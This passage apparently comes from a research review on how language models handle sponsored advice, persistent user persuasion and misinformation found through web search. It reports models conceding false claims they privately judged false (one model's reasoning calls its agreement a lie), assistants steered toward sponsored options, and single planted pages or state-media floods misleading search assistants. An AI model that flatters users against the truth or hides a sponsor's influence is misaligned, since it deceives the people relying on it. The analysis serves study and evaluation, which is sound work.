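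An agent also needs to watch for undisclosed motives, particularly since advertising aimed at agents is already a commercial practice, according to *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026). Models may be too charitable to do this well. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared motive ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with people's ratings, and found that the models understated malice and overstated virtue. The models were simulating human respondents, not evaluating advice, so it is unclear whether they would also be too charitable towards a salesman.

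None of these experiments measures what an agent does after learning how much its adviser earns from each option. Giving agents this information in Robinson and colleagues' tasks would show whether they act on a known incentive or only mention it when asked.

Sometimes the assistant has a conflict of interest because the company that runs it has instructed it to favour a sponsor. This matters because conversation can influence what people choose more than advertising does. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which persuasion in conversation led people to choose sponsored e-books substantially more often than placement in search results did.

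*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) tested assistants whose instructions hinted at a sponsorship deal for a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so 53.0% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively. The models already had what they needed to compare the flights fairly, but many did so only when asked.

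## Holding or changing an answer over a long persuasive conversation

A model usually receives advice from a sponsor or a stranger once, but a user who disagrees with its answer can keep arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors at traffic lights detect metal. The user, played by another language model, insisted that they detect weight. DeepSeek still kept to its answer at the ninth turn, but it agreed with the user at the twelfth. In its written reasoning for that turn, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply didn't include one.

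Experiments on this problem share a basic design. The model first answers a question without outside influence. If it answers correctly, a partner argues for a false answer over several turns, and the researchers record the model's answer, and often its confidence, after each turn. An early example is *The Earth is Flat because...* (2023), in which Xu and colleagues used repetition, argument, and appeals to credibility and emotion. Under this pressure, models came to assert falsehoods, including that the Earth is flat.

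### What counts as changing an answer

A model may agree with the user's answer in its reply but still give its original answer to a separate test question. It may give the user's answer to the test question too, but only while the user's argument is in its context. Or it may keep the user's answer in later conversations that don't include the argument.

Tang and colleagues measure the model's replies in the conversation, and count a collapse only when the model states the false claim as its own view, without conditions. Two other studies, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) and *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), measure answers to a test question. After each turn, the researchers ask the original question again and leave the question and its answer out of the conversation. This removes the pressure to please the user, but the user's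 arguments can still affect the answer. Those arguments must have been in the context for the answers to change as often as they did, because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same throughout a conversation.

For the same reason, a new conversation starts from the original answer unless something carries over information from the old conversation. Many assistants now have a memory that can do this. If DeepSeek had saved a note that traffic lights weigh cars, it might treat the note as an established fact the next week. The experiments below measure change within a single session, so they do not show how often changed answers carry over to later sessions.

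### Resistance and receptiveness

As with false documents, a test with only false challenges rewards a model that never changes its answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a user challenges every answer, arguing for a wrong answer on those 60 questions and for the right answer on the other 40.

| How the model responds | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
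|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Always yields | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Yields half the time, at random | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| Makes the right choice 80% of the time | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80 |

The model in the last row is the most useful, but it would score lower than the one that never yields on a test with only false challenges. Whether always yielding works better than never yielding also depends on how much the model knows. If it had first answered only 30 questions correctly, it would end with 70 right answers by always yielding and 30 by never yielding.

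Tan and colleagues measured both abilities in nine models from 2023 and 2024, using multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and on safety. They argued for the right answer when a model was wrong, and for the most plausible wrong answer when it was right. The table shows results for five models on the knowledge questions after three turns.

| Model | Right at first | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a correction | Difference |
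|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 96.4% | 25.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 67.8% | 85.0% | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2.1 |

Llama accepted nearly everything it was told. GPT-4o was the best at telling good challenges from bad, though it still gave up about half of its correct answers. Tan and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 27.3%, a figure that also includes the questions it got wrong from the start.

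They also suggest that more capable models become stubborn because they rely too much on their own knowledge, but the evidence for this on the knowledge questions is weak. GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections than Llama, but slightly more than Qwen2-7B, a much smaller and less accurate model. The description fits GPT-4o better on the safety questions, where it gave up only 12.5% of its right answers and accepted only 26.3% of corrections.

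As with a single hint, giving up a right answer can be reasonable if the model is unsure of it and expects the user to be right. Tan and colleagues gave no evidence of how reliable the user was, so their results can show whether a model distinguishes true claims from false ones, but not how often it should have yielded overall.

On safety questions, five of the seven open models gave up correct answers more readily than they accepted corrections, so arguments for an unsafe option worked better than arguments for the safe one.

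Tan and colleagues also warn that newer open models are more sycophantic than their predecessors, because the newer models gave up more of their right answers on the safety questions. But in two of the three pairs of models compared, the newer one also accepted more corrections. Qwen2.5-7B gave up right answers at a rate 31 percentage points higher than Qwen2-7B and accepted corrections at a rate 33 points higher, so it had become easier to persuade in either direction. Only Llama-3.1-8B both gave up more right answers and accepted fewer corrections than its predecessor.

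### The first challenge and the ones after it

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the first turn had the largest effect. Huang and colleagues gave six models yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, then argued against the right answer for four turns. The first turn's effect was extreme in Llama 3.2-3B, where it produced 82.5% of all changes. The table, which uses an updated version of Xu and colleagues' method, shows the percentage of answers that the arguments did not change from right to wrong. The last column gives the average turn at which answers to general-knowledge questions changed, counting an answer that never changed as 6.

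| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Recognising hate speech | Average turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 1.3 |

A high average can come from many answers that never changed and a few that changed immediately, so it does not show that a model changed its answers slowly. Larger models were not always more resistant to persuasion. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model kept fewer answers than its 7-billion-parameter model on two of the three subjects.

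The evidence roughly justifies a large first effect on the model's answer, followed by smaller ones. When a user first names an answer, she shows what she thinks. Repeating it adds almost no information, just as a second copy of a document should count for nothing. Good new arguments could justify further change.

Tan and colleagues compared repeating an answer with six ways of supporting it. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, adding evidence raised the acceptance of corrections from 78.1% to 85.8%, averaged over both sets of questions. It raised the acceptance of falsehoods slightly more, from 32.2% to 40.9%. A language model had written the supporting arguments for both sides, so the presence of an argument was little indication of which side was right. The small open models gave up 76.0% of their right answers after repetition alone, and no form of argument made them give up more.

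Huang and colleagues varied who was speaking, how the message was worded and how the instructions described the model. No approach was consistently the most effective. GPT-4o-mini kept its answer 19 percentage points less often on average when the instructions gave it low self-esteem. Mistral kept its answer more often when the message came from someone with authority, and on hate speech the rate rose from 45.5% to 75.4%.

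### Confidence and change of mind

In their experiment with a fictitious adviser, Kumaran and colleagues also tested how a model's confidence in its first answer affects whether it abandons that answer. They recorded the probability that Gemma 3 12B assigned to its answer about a city's latitude. When they asked again, they either left that answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0% of its answers if they were hidden from it, but only 39.2% if they were visible. Seeing its own answer made it more confident even without any advice. In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier answers stay visible, which should help it resist persuasion but could also make it keep a concession once it has written one down. Still, when the researchers replaced its answer to a very easy question with the wrong one, Gemma corrected it in about three quarters of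 cases.

The hidden condition also shows how confident the model had to be before it kept its answer. On a question with two options, the model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which it should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

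Gemma would therefore usually give up an answer it held with 70% confidence if an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss disagreed. On average, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, and about 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. Even moderate overreactions to each objection could add up over a long argument, though this experiment stopped after one objection.

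Asking a model how sure it is can make it easier to persuade, even though people who reflect on their attitudes tend to hold them more firmly. When Huang and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. On hate speech, the share of answers that Qwen 2.5-7B held fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, whereas Mistral's share rose by 36 percentage points on general knowledge. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually declined over the preceding turns. A falling rating could therefore warn that an answer is about to change, but asking for the rating also affects how the model behaves.

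### Longer arguments with current models

These experiments used older or smaller models and short, prepared arguments. Tang and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 in conversations of up to 25 turns. A simulated user answered each reply with a new one-sentence objection and could never concede. Half of the 200 opening questions were based on a false fact and half on a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model had endorsed the false claim by a given turn.

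| Model | False fact, turn 5 | False fact, turn 10 | False fact, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The percentages can only rise from turn to turn, because each conversation ended at the first collapse. The size of the rise still matters, because a five-turn test would have missed more than half of the false facts that GPT-5.6 Terra eventually endorsed. The figures for false facts also include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not give the right position at the start.

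DeepSeek abandoned its answer by the fifth turn in 50% of conversations when the user adapted to its replies, but in 20% when the researchers used fixed objections. This may partly explain why the first challenge had the largest effect in the earlier experiments, where the arguments did not respond to what the model had said. One weakness of the design is that Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and judged the replies, including its own. A human who checked 100 of the judgements agreed with 88.

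The two studies got different results for emotional appeals. Tan and colleagues found them the least effective kind of support. In Tang and colleagues' conversations, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20.0% of turns with a faulty logical argument and 21.6% with plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. The studies also used different measures. Tang and colleagues scored how firmly a reply stated the truth, and a model may soften its tone for an upset user without changing the option it would pick in a test.

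Tang and colleagues' test doesn't include cases where a persistent user is right. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If she says only that she needs the model to take her side, it should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. But if she produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view.

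Researchers tested eight models over five exchanges with a simulated user. Sycophancy, which here includes undeserved praise and unfair weighing of evidence, ranged from 26.2% of conversations for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The most common failure was yielding to pressure without new evidence, which happened in a third of conversations on average. For most scenarios, the researchers chose between two candidates, preferring one that another model had failed, so ordinary conversations would probably produce lower rates.

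At least 54 scenarios tested whether models would update on good evidence, and no model ever failed to. This is encouraging, but the evidence in those scenarios may just have been too clear to miss. A harder test would use evidence that is good but incomplete.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4% in Gemini and from 27.4% to 3.1% in GPT-6 Astra. The models still updated on evidence, but they became colder. In scenarios that tested whether a model recognised what the user was going through, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy reduced sycophancy to 24.9% in Gemini and 8.2% in Astra without making them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

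### Training for both

Tan and colleagues also tried to train a model to resist false challenges and accept true ones, extending a method that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues proposed in 2025. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B only to refute false arguments and another to accept correct ones as well.

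The table shows results on questions held back from training. The "right at the end" columns are calculated from the published rates and give the model's accuracy if a user challenged every answer, as in the worked example.

| Training | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Knowledge: right at the end | Safety: gave up a right answer | Safety: accepted a correction | Safety: right at the end |
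|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 63% | 94% | 72% | 24% |
| Resist only | 7% | 14% | 43% | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Resist and accept | 74% | 89% | 66% | 14% | 70% | 84% |

A model trained only to resist persuasion hardly ever changed its answers. It did worse on the knowledge questions than the untrained model, which accepted almost every claim, because so many of its initial answers were wrong. Training a model both to resist and to accept persuasion worked better, but it scored only about 3 points higher than the untrained model.

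On the safety questions, training for both made the model far more discerning. Tan and colleagues recommend it as the better balance. However, the resist-only model had higher final accuracy, because training had already raised its initial accuracy to 90% and left few mistakes to correct. A developer choosing between them would therefore need to know how often the model and its users are each wrong.

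The results for the two subjects probably differ because the model could learn a general rule for only one of them. On the safety questions, the right option is always the safe one, so a general preference for safe options is enough to tell good arguments from bad. No such rule exists for facts about law or engineering. The training and test arguments also followed the same templates, so people who argue differently might get different results.

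Huang and colleagues trained all six of their models only to resist persuasion, using 400 examples for each. The share of answers GPT-4o-mini held rose from 60.1% to 98.6%, and Mistral's rose from 35.7% to 79.3%, but Llama 3.3-70B's barely changed, from 13.1% to 13.7%. Instructing the same three models to maintain correct answers raised their shares to 95.0%, 72.1% and 39.2%, respectively. None of the test conversations contained a valid correction, so these scores don't measure whether the models would accept one.

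### Drift without a right answer

A conversation can also change positions that are neither right nor wrong. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. When the partner tried to persuade them with relevant information, the rates were 72.7% and 27.2%.

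Reading had a smaller effect than debate. After reading long political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models searched for material themselves and wrote a report, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions. GPT-5's stated positions were therefore fairly stable when it was asked twice, so most of the change after debate was probably not random.

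The models may not have been weighing the texts' arguments. In one test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions, and it changed the same share when Geng and colleagues hid the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic. They suggest that the general framing of the text caused the change. The model may simply have continued with the slant of what it had been reading.

*Drift No More?* (2025) compared a model's word probabilities with those of a reference model in the same conversation, and found that the drift between them did not increase without limit as the conversation got longer. But this drift does not measure whether either model is right, so the model could settle on a false answer and keep giving it.

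### Is "belief" the right word?

Researchers often call the change in these experiments a change of belief. Geng and colleagues define a stated belief as the model's response to a question about what it believes, and they measure actions separately. They accept that neither measure has to match anything inside the model. Huang and colleagues also use the term "stated beliefs", by which they mean yes-or-no answers. These definitions are clear enough to test, but they leave out much of what "belief" means when applied to people, whose beliefs usually last beyond one conversation, affect what they do and don't depend on who is asking.

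Geng and colleagues found that models' stated positions and actions changed by different amounts. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its actions, such as which tool it chose for a task. GPT-5 changed more of its statements than its actions. Under sustained persuasion, stated positions changed early and then settled, while actions continued to change.

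A model's confidence does not identify a single underlying belief either. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probability a model gives the words of its answer reflects the evidence and whether the answer is right. The confidence it reports when asked more closely reflects how ready it is to commit to that answer. A persuasive conversation could change one of these without changing the other.

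The strongest evidence that models sometimes concede without changing their belief comes from their written reasoning. When models gave in during Tang and colleagues' conversations about false facts, their reasoning still contained the right position in 83% of the cases examined for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models knew the truth and chose to please the user. This fits the traffic-light conversation well, since DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that its own answer was a lie. The conclusion is less certain in other cases, because a model may mention the right position only as something it said earlier, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced an answer.

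Children who agreed with a wrong majority about the length of a line still chose the longest strip when they had to build a bridge. A similar test for models would follow the argument over whether traffic lights detect weight or metal with a task that depends on the answer, such as advising a cyclist whose light, metal-framed bicycle never triggers the signal. If the model had accepted the false claim about weight only to be agreeable, its advice should still be to stop where the sensor can detect the metal. If it advised her to add weight, the claim would have changed more than its replies in the argument. Repeating the task in a new conversation, with and without the assistant's saved memory, would show whether the change had lasted.

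## Search assistants and misinformation on the live web

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked Mistral's assistant Vibe whether millions of people in Taiwan had signed an online petition to impeach their president. Vibe answered in English that there was no credible evidence of one, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Lin and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, including this one.

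In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents the model read. In a product like Vibe, search software finds the documents first, and the results may determine the answer before the model compares the sources.

### From a question to an answer

An assistant that searches the web usually works in five steps, and an unreliable page can get through at each of them.

| Step | How an unreliable page gets in | What can keep it out or discount it |
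|---|---|---|
| Search | The query's language or wording matches mostly unreliable pages | Searching in other languages, or for fact-checks |
| Ranking | The page matches the question closely | Ranking reliable sites higher |
| Selection | Several passages repeat one story | Blocking known bad sites and grouping copies |
| Synthesis | The model repeats a passage without weighing it | Comparing the passages with one another and with what the model knows |
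| Citation | A link makes the claim look checked | Naming the publisher and anyone who disputes the claim |

Companies keep the details of these systems private, so outsiders have to infer from answers and citations which step failed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, using five-option questions based on stories that the BBC had just published in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. Users should expect lower accuracy, because the average fell from 86.9% to about 71% in a one-day check without the answer options.

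Three language models sorted the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. They agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of the errors, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the chatbots tested. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot did not find a relevant page or enough information. In another 32.7%, it answered from a page on the same subject that gave different details. It overrode the retrieved pages with its own beliefs or reasoning in only 8.2%, and misread the right page in 3.3%. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval causes most errors. This is plausible, but the model itself often writes the search queries and picks the pages, so some of these retrieval failures are the model's own.

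One question in Hindi asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC article gave 7%, but the model used English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%. Suzgun and colleagues count this as an error, though the figures may describe different years or groups. It was one of many such substitutions in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. A model can't weigh two conflicting figures if only one of them is in its context.

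Publishers also affect which pages an assistant can retrieve. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini almost never did. The researchers suspect the BBC's restrictions on AI companies that copy its pages explain this difference. If reliable publishers block assistants and propaganda sites allow them, the assistants will retrieve a less reliable selection of the web.

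Citations are a weak sign that an answer is right. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and ranked third. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

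### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims in the news for its *AI False Claims Monitor*. Analysts choose ten false claims and write three prompts about each. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true. A "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for details. A "malign actor" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, such as an article promoting the claim. The analysts record whether the chatbot debunks the claim, repeats it or gives no answer. They count an answer that repeats the claim as misinformation, even if it adds a warning, unless it also refutes the claim.

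| Audit | Chatbots | Prompts counted | Repeated the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | All three types | 18% |
| June 2025 | 11 | All three types | 28.5% |
| August 2025 | 10 | All three types | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | All three types | More than 28% |
| July 2026, English | 11 | Innocent and leading | 24% |
| July 2026, Mandarin | 11 | Innocent and leading | 33% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) explains the rise to 35% by the spread of web search. Chatbots gave no answer to 31% of prompts in August 2024, but answered all of them a year later. A broader failure rate in NewsGuard's press release (2025), which also counts unanswered prompts, fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots therefore debunked more claims, 65% instead of 51%, but also repeated more. Among the prompts they answered, the share with false answers rose from 26%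 to 35%, a real increase but far from a doubling.

The rankings of individual chatbots are much less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude repeated 10% of the false claims in August 2025 and Gemini 16.67%. With 30 prompts each, that is a difference of 3 answers versus 5. The ten claims also change between audits, so a chatbot's score may rise or fall because the claims were harder or easier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the source of the January figure, again used only ten claims.

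Trusting reputable outlets would not have prevented every failure. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) describes a claim from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. *The Telegraph* and News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, both carried the claim, and six of 11 chatbots repeated it. The airline denied it, and the tracking website confirmed that none of the airline's planes had entered Iranian airspace. The airline and the website were better sources here than the two outlets because they had direct access to the flight records.

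### Manipulation or missing coverage?

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. The network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts it at 150 sites. NewsGuard suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or retrieve.

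Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagree. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only 4 answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

The researchers attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Three of the questions concerned widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. Five questions from NewsGuard's report produced 14 of the citations. The other 20 came from questions the researchers modelled on obscure Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

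This pattern fits their explanation but does not establish it. The obscure questions also closely matched the stories' content, and a search engine might have returned the Pravda pages for that reason alone. Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations and Grok the other 6, so the results may reflect one product's search system more than chatbots in general.

Missing coverage is a weaker explanation for the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, but it never cited a Pravda site. It may have relied on other pages, learned the claims in training or guessed. The study shows that the false answers seldom cited Pravda pages, but it can't rule out that similar text influenced the models during training. Lin and Blachez cite a 2026 study in *Nature* that makes such influence plausible. It found that in a widely used training dataset, almost a quarter of the text about China's political leaders and institutions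 overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media.

Lin and Blachez's own results support the importance of coverage. The table shows how often chatbots repeated pro-China false claims.

| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Subject made a larger difference than language, although NewsGuard's headline emphasises language. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little of Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media dominate the search results even in English. But with five claims on each subject, the Taiwanese claims may simply have been harder to check.

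The two explanations are also compatible. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, says hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting data voids, and Lawfare makes a similar argument. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this can happen, but doubt that Pravda does it, because the network republishes almost everything instead of choosing neglected topics. The distinction largely disappears for invented events, because inventing an event also creates a data void. No reliable outlet covers the event until somebody notices the claim and debunks it.

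### How the questions determine the rate

NewsGuard found 33% and Alyukov and colleagues 5% partly because of timing. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that its audits test claims in the month when they are spreading, and that chatbots can cite debunkings once these appear. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions more than a month after the audit appeared. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test of two of these questions, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. NewsGuard's rates therefore better describe how chatbots handle a false claim in its first weeks than how they handle it later.

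A chatbot's overall rate of repeating false claims also depends on the mix of prompts. If it repeats them in response to 10% of innocent prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malign ones, its overall rate is 33% when tested with equal numbers of each type. The rate falls to 20% without the malign prompts, and to 10% with innocent prompts alone. NewsGuard defends including leading and malign prompts because some real users write them. That justifies testing them, but not weighting the three types equally, since nobody outside the companies knows how common each type is. Writing propaganda on request is also a serious failure, but it may not be a failure to judge sources, because the chatbot might identify the same claim as false if asked.

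In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. They asked a neutral and a leading question about each claim, but left out malign prompts. In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots rejected that premise, and on average they debunked about three quarters of the claims.

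NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine could pass because of a single good link that a user might never click. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

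None of these audits tests how a chatbot treats surprising claims that are true, so a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score. Suzgun and colleagues' main test has the opposite limitation, because its questions describe real events. When they added subtle false premises, accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Noticing the false premise was not enough to answer correctly. The model that noticed it most often, 80% of the time, was less accurate than the top model, which noticed it only 59% of the time but was better at finding the right page. A fair audit would test chatbots on a mix of true and false claims that are equally obscure, while those claims are spreading.

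### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that never took place. Futurism reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated his claim within 24 hours, but Claude did not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a statement that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

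The models must have found the page by searching, because a single day is too short for it to have influenced them through training, although the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the test under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The page probably ranked highly because no other page answered the question, which makes this a data void that one person created and filled.

The chatbots had good reason to discount this source, even though it is plausible that journalists eat hot dogs. The only evidence for Germain's victory came from Germain himself, who gained from the claim. His assurance that the page was not satire added nothing, since someone joking could write the same thing. An answer that attributed the ranking to his own website would have been accurate and let the reader judge. The same weakness matters more in shopping, where a company can publish a ranking with its own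 product at the top.

The answers changed once the test became known. According to Gizmodo, Google later replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. A reader commenting on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) found that Grok now described the page as a deliberate fake. These corrections may apply only to this claim, because reports about the hoax gave the assistants new pages to find. Germain's test shows that a single page can be enough to mislead an assistant, but it used only one invented fact, so it can't show how often this happens.

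### What developers say assistants should do

OpenAI pointed NPR to a passage in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to the passage, assistants should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that the company designed Claude to point out when claims are disputed and when sources may conflict or have a particular viewpoint. Mistral told NewsGuard that Vibe relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones. Microsoft and Perplexity said their users should check the cited sources.

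According to these statements, OpenAI and Anthropic expect the model to judge its sources, Mistral uses software to remove some of them beforehand, and Microsoft and Perplexity leave part of the checking to the reader. OpenAI's rule works best when reliable sources exist and agree. It helps less with the Taiwanese petition, which is not a scientific question and which few reliable outlets had covered.

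ChatGPT nevertheless handled the petition well in NPR's test, telling the user that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, but they may also be more common on topics with little other coverage.

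### Filtering and weighting sources

Blocking a website is easy and keeps all of its text away from the model, but the blocklist has to be complete and current. Vibe cited Xinhua despite Mistral's blacklist, and Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites that a French government agency had linked to employees of Chinese state media. Blocking also removes true information, such as what a government has officially announced, and it would not have stopped the claim about the cargo plane.

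Software can block known false claims instead of websites. NewsGuard sells an assistant that checks its answers against the company's catalogue of 64,000 such claims. This should help with falsehoods already in the catalogue, but not with new ones. NewsGuard advertises the product with failure rates from its own audits, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Independent tests like NPR's are useful for that reason, although NewsGuard supplied the false claims and fact-checks that NPR used.

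Credibility-weighted retrieval keeps all the pages but gives more influence to the more reliable ones. Suppose three state media pages, each right 60% of the time, report that the petition exists, and one independent outlet that is right 90% of the time reports that it does not. If all four err independently, multiplying their likelihood ratios lowers the probability that the petition exists from 50% to 27%. Counting pages would instead have favoured its existence by three to one.

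Weighting can't make up for the missing independent outlet if the search doesn't find it. With only the three state pages, the same calculation gives 77%. A system that recognised the motive behind those pages would give them almost no weight on this subject and leave the probability at about 50%. Its best answer would then be that it could not confirm the petition. NewsGuard would count that answer as a failure to debunk, although it would describe the evidence accurately.

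The model also needs good reliability ratings, and its own ratings of news sites are only moderately accurate. In a small test in *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b assessed how trustworthy its documents were before it revised an answer. Accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or one more correct answer in about 600 questions.

### Showing the disagreement

When an assistant can't tell which source is right, it can report that they disagree. ConflictScore measures whether it does. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with every document, which may support it, contradict it or be irrelevant. Older measures accept a claim if any document supports it. Liu and colleagues instead calculate two scores:

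conflict count = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

conflict ratio = average of contradicting / (supporting + contradicting)

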